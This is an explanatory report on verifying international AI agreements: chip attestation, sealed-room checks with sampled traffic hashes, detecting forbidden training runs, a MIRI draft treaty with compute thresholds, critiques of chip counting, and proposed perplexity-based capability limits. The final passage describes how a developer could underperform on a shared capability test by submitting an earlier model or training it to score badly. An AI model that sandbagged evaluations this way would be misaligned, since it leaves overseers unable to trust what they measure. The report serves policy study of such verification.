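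An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. A rival has little reason to trust a chip designed and made by the owner's allies, and the owner would have the same doubt about a chip from the rival. One solution would be a data center that both sides trust, where a state would send its model for testing. The facility would limit outgoing data and its staff's outside contacts. Scher and Thiergart think it could be in a neutral country. Both governments would still need to trust every supplier of its hardware.

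Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers should stop prioritizing chips that rival states both trust. Attackers can hide changes in a chip that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He proposes instead that each side use its own computers, with only simple optical parts between them.

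In this system, devices on the data center's outside connections hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. A splitter made of fused glass fiber, which has no electronics, gives the owner a copy of the outgoing signal. The owner recalculates the hashes to make sure nothing else left, and keeps the traffic in case the inspector later asks about it.

The inspector then chooses some of the hashes at random. The owner sends the matching data and the weights into a sealed room in its own data center. The room has at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation and checks it against the rules. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room. The inspector never receives the weights, even though the inspector's cluster has used them.

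If the machines disagree, no verdict is released. A missing verdict could itself reveal one bit of information, so the parties would agree in advance how many faults to tolerate. At one bit per fault, leaking the illustrative model would take 8 trillion faults, although a short secret would take far fewer. Technical errors could also cause disagreements. If inspectors treated every error as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused every error, a cheating party could blame its violations on faulty equipment. Cankaya leaves the political procedure for such cases unresolved.

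Random checks work well against frequent violations. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the chance of catching one as

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^number of checks*

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false one, however much traffic the data center handles. The chance falls to 0.3 percent if only one in a million is false. The method could therefore enforce a rule on mass use more easily than a ban on asking one dangerous question, and it covers only declared sites.

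### How close these methods are to use

Estimates of when the technology will be ready depend heavily on how much effort governments make. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of the main technical methods as medium and gave wide ranges for the time they would take. Harack and colleagues considered the broader task of verifying rules on computing in data centers, and judged that states could not do it with the technology then available but could after five years of serious effort.

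| Task | Estimated time or readiness | Later or related work |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights in the data center that trained them | 1 to 5 years (Scher and Thiergart) | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* specifies hardware limits on outgoing data |
| Test a model securely on protected chips | 1 to 4 years (Scher and Thiergart) | *PAL*M* extends attestation to large generative models |
| Build a data center that both sides trust | 1 to 6 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Cankaya proposes sealed rooms with separate computers instead |
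| Verify rules on computing in data centers | Not yet, but possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Cankaya and colleagues designed a device to hash all outside traffic |

The shortest period Scher and Thiergart estimated ended in November 2025. Work since then has made some of the tasks more specific, but much of it is designs and early tests. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The demonstration would test whether the device works but not whether it could resist a determined government. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress on the open problems, which include having independent teams try to break the systems.

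Some older methods could start sooner. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up whistleblower programs and interviews with AI staff in less than a year. Someone might report a copy on a disk in an undeclared building, which no network device would detect. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. One person can copy a file, so there may be few people to interview.

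Governments can also add some of these methods later than others. Cankaya designed his system to fit existing AI hardware, so a state could install it after a model was already in use. He hopes to keep its cost below 10 percent of the hardware's cost, and ideally below 1 percent. Containment has to start before anyone makes an uncontrolled copy, so Scher and Thiergart list security for model weights among the work that governments should begin before they have an agreement to verify.

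## Proposed AI agreements and their critics, 2023 to 2026

Because nobody can reliably count copies of a model, most people who have drafted AI agreements propose counting the chips that models need and the operations used to train them. Critics reply that chips are a poor analogue for uranium, and that a limit on training operations becomes less effective as methods improve, because the same number of operations can produce a more capable model.

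### Catching a large training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might detect a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.) Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of any model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. An inspector would pick chips at random, read the saved copies, and repeat parts of the recorded run to check that it produces those weights. A saved copy that matched no permitted run would reveal a violation. The two sides would exchange hashes of this material, so the developer would not have to hand over its model or data. Countries that make chips would also track sales so that nobody could build up a secret supply.

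The scheme would give chips something like the lasting record that neutrons leave in a reactor's graphite. It would also need few inspections. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a state's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the 1,000 about 95 percent of the time.

Shavit acknowledged that his scheme could not control a model once it was trained. Someone who completed an illegal training run could copy the weights without detection and run them on consumer graphics cards. He thought policing people's personal computers to prevent this would be unethical. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needed.

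### A draft treaty that counts chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went much further, drafting a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will does not exist. The draft is still useful to people who don't share MIRI's fears, because it works out in detail how states might count chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty controls hardware because software is considerably harder to monitor than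 nuclear weapons.

The draft limits the number of operations used in training. The times below are based on chips running at half their rated speed, which Scher and colleagues call a realistic but optimistic assumption.

| Operations in the run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval | Up to 7 days | Up to 3 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site | 7 days to 2 years | 3 hours to 12 days |
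| Post-training above 10²³ | Banned | Over 73 days | Over 28 hours |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Banned | Over 2 years | Over 12 days |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow, and the licensing threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule was a hundred times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from a run of any given size. They note that earlier treaties also set limits below what states already had, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made several navies scrap large warships. They also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It is perhaps the closer parallel, since it restricted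 a step that states needed to develop larger warheads but did not limit the number of warheads.

The treaty would inventory chips. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. States would list their clusters, with serial numbers where available, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so the treaty would resolve doubtful cases against the owner, as the INF Treaty did with closed missile canisters.

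The coalition could also cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. This would lengthen breakout time, the time a state would need to go from compliance to a banned capability. Inspectors could then count chips the way missiles are counted under treaties, by adding production to last year's stock and subtracting certified destruction. Chip production is easier to monitor than the production of most goods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to be able to locate data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

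At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the draft would let inspectors restrict those connections. If inspectors still could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, probably makes training and inference harder to tell apart, because much of its computation goes into generating attempts, which is inference.

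The draft also gives the United States and China the kind of veto that Bernard Baruch wanted to deny the great powers in 1946. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would need the consent of both governments, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence agencies to make up for this. As a last resort, the draft authorizes sabotage and military strikes against projects that aim at superintelligence.

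### Models that already exist

The treaty would leave existing weights in place but limit how much anyone could change them. In their notes on the training limits, Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. They accept that nobody could stop people from using the many models whose weights had been published. All further training of an older model would count as post-training, with a limit of 10²³ operations, or about 3 percent of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Because this limit applies to each run, negotiators would also have to specify how to add up several runs on the same model.

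Existing models would thus remain available, much as existing plutonium would under a fissile material cut-off that covered only future production. States could keep copying them and running them on declared chips. They could also improve a weak model by distilling a stronger one. The earlier example of distillation took about 7 × 10²¹ operations, too few for even the reporting rule to apply. These gaps matter less for a treaty that aims to prevent models more capable than any that exist.

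Existing weights matter a great deal if the model is already dangerous, as Scher and colleagues admit. If developers had trained a system that could cause catastrophe just by running, states would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive than anything in the draft agreement. They also say it is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work than to verify that nobody is creating a new one. In August 2025 they thought the problem was manageable, because it was not obvious that the models of the time could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much.

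That judgment is now more than a year old, and anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in hacking tests. A treaty signed today would probably need some rule on inference, at least for hacking, although being good at hacking is not the same as being able to build superintelligence.

The draft's exemption for small clusters would make such a rule hard to apply. Sixteen H100s would take two years to complete a forbidden training run, so a training limit can exempt them, but they can run the illustrative 1-terabyte model.

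### Keeping weights from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines chip tracking with security for model weights. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that a treaty halting AI development would fail because states could not verify it. They argue that great powers will instead deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them dominance. Sabotage would range from hacking to, in an extreme case, attacks on data centers. Like a limit on training, it works best before a model is finished, because destroying a data center ends the training run inside it but does not remove copies of a finished model stored elsewhere.

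Their other measures target terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a license naming the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its own location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, from the time signals take to travel between it and known landmarks. It would shut down if it was in the wrong country.

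In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose securing model weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not a superpower. Keeping out the best state spies could take years and would mean removing many of the researchers on whom American companies depend. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies. They consider publishing a model's weights potentially far worse than theft by a rival power, because publication makes the model permanently available to everyone. They therefore suggest an international agreement, with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

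Security of this kind can restrict how many people hold a dangerous model, which is what matters with terrorists. It could not support a limit between the superpowers, because each would have to assume that the other had copies of its models. Chip tracking also helps only with models that need many chips. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading ones by a year or less, so a group willing to wait may not need a controlled chip.

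### Whether chips can replace uranium

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that nuclear controls work because suppliers can keep enriched uranium and plutonium from others, and that AI has no equivalent input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may in time match the leading manufacturers, and better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Trained models are software that companies want to distribute widely to make money.

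Much of this criticism applies more to denying chips to a rival than to counting them by agreement. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which fails once outsiders can make the product themselves. A treaty that included China would not depend on China lacking good factories, because inspectors would monitor Chinese factories too. Smuggling would still distort the count, but nuclear controls were imperfect too. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it.

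They also point out that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A few hidden chips are therefore easier to tolerate than a hidden bomb, though the argument doesn't extend to a hidden copy of a model.

Their point about open models is harder to answer. If free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, crime and military work, states have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and a limit on the largest clusters would not affect most uses. Such a limit could still delay the next generation of models, but it would do little to stop an army from using last year's model to plan its supplies or analyze intelligence.

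Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that every country has. Standards can make the use of AI safer, but they can't replace arms control because they don't limit how much capability a state may have.

### Counting and capping as a category error

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to any such agreement with China. They call it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI, which they regard as a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapon. The same model can draft a legal document, then a fraudulent email, and then help design a protein, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.

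The critics' objection is right about weights and their use, for the same reasons that a cap on copies fails, but it does not follow that there is nothing to count. The critics include chip time among the things that no one can inspect or cap, yet they also want to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and to extend the controls to chips already sold. To enforce this, the American government would need to know where the chips were and who was using them, which is a large part of what a ceiling on chip time requires. The important difference is that a ceiling needs inspectors in Chinese data centers, and therefore China's consent, while an export ban does not.

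Dodge and Hochberg think those inspectors would achieve nothing. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while China's government would cheat, as Germany did after the First World War and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. The Soviet record is more mixed than this suggests. The secret germ weapons program grew under a ban that had no inspectors, whereas Baker found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty and its successors. This record gives more reason to doubt unverified promises than verified ones. Dodge and Hochberg reply that companies' trade secrets make effective verification of AI impossible. In 2001, roughly the same argument helped to end the talks on inspecting biological laboratories.

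They also give examples of how hard chips are to track. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly deceived server makers about the destination of restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organizations that had sought access to such chips through cloud services, without importing any. A count of chips by country would miss these customers, but inspectors at the data center might detect them, because under the draft treaty they would check what the chips compute, regardless of who rents them.

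Denial also works only for a limited time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the Western advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If China then made enough chips of its own, the United States would have lost its advantage without securing an agreement.

### Discovering a violation too late

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, without capping capability. Both would gain protection against surprise, though a country that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to join. He argues that even this agreement fails if inspectors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, because the other country would then learn of the run without any advance warning.

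Shavit's inspectors, who would look for forbidden runs from the previous few months, could easily be too late in this sense. The draft treaty requires approval before a run begins, but nobody would request approval for a run at a secret site. If a state hid 10,000 H100s, they would complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours at half their rated speed. Once both governments had agreed to an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and by then the weights could have been copied elsewhere.

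A model of that size would not be very valuable today, because better ones are free to download. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the same chips for almost four months, which leaves more time to find them. Warning therefore depends mainly on finding hidden chips before anyone uses them. Records of chip production and sales may help more with this than inspections of training runs.

For known sites, Daley recommends chips that attest to what they are doing during a run, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps. He also expects better monitoring to create new objections. Records of chip use can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and a rival could keep them and analyze them years later with better AI. A government that fears this will hand over less. The other side will then be less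 sure of compliance, and its politicians will demand closer inspection.

Technical experts cannot settle how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical expert's judgment. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. He suggests that the two countries test monitoring methods together before their positions harden.

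### How limits wear away

A limit on training computation becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in two years, and its training would fall below the reporting threshold of 10²² after a little more than four years. Training it on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would take two years today but only nine days after four years of such progress.

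Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and they cite the American "born secret" rule as a precedent. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them. The nuclear record suggests that such a ban would delay discoveries more than prevent them, since determined governments found the hydrogen bomb's secret for themselves. Research on algorithms also doesn't depend on a material that governments can restrict, as nuclear weapons depend on uranium.

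Inference-time scaling is another way around a training limit. A model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out a longer chain of thought, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Neither method changes the weights, and Daley notes that the technique can add new capabilities without a new training run. Instead of running 130,000 ordinary tasks a day, the state with 1,000 H100s could run 1,300 difficult ones and use a hundred times as much computation on each.

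Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much each contributed. This matters for a treaty because a training limit covers the operations used in reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, but not those used to produce longer answers.

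Inference-time scaling is a problem for training thresholds, but it is also a reason to count chips, because the longer answers still need them. A cap on chips limits both the number of tasks a state can do and the computation it can spend on each.

Falling costs are a problem for both. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies greatly with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. If the whole 13-fold fall came from getting more out of the same chips, a state that kept to 1,000 chips could do next year what would take 13,000 today.

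The gain per chip is probably smaller than the fall in prices suggests, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Some of the gain also comes from training new, small models that match older, larger ones. A treaty that limited only chips would therefore lose force quickly, and limiting training and research as well would slow that loss.

The draft allows its technical body to lower the thresholds as methods improve, though the United States and China can each veto a change. Each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under inspection. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

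### Limiting capability itself

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they settled for counting operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, with perplexity as the shared measure.

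Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it always gives the actual next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can measure it repeatedly during training, so they could in principle stop before they cross a limit.

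The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that, before post-training, OpenAI measures its models' loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the plan proposed by Pachocki, the chief scientist, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

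On November 30, two other OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how capable AI becomes, with new safeguards before each increase, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, according to The Rupture Brief.

A limit on capability suits copyable weights better than a limit on quantity. If nobody makes a model above the limit, there is none to copy, steal or publish. But every developer able to exceed the limit would have to comply, including the Chinese companies that publish their weights, because a single violation could make the forbidden model available to everyone.

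Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and pointed out that each company tests on its own private code, so their numbers are not comparable. He also warned that a cap on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief notes that this gap opened after the stage of training that loss measures.

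A common test on text that no company had seen would make the figures comparable, but it would also give a developer close to the limit a reason to score badly. The developer could submit an earlier version of its model or train the model to predict that kind of text poorly. Inspectors would need to know that they were testing the real model, and would still have to measure what post-training and longer reasoning added to it. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. They could watch a training run and test the finished model, but only at companies that let them in.
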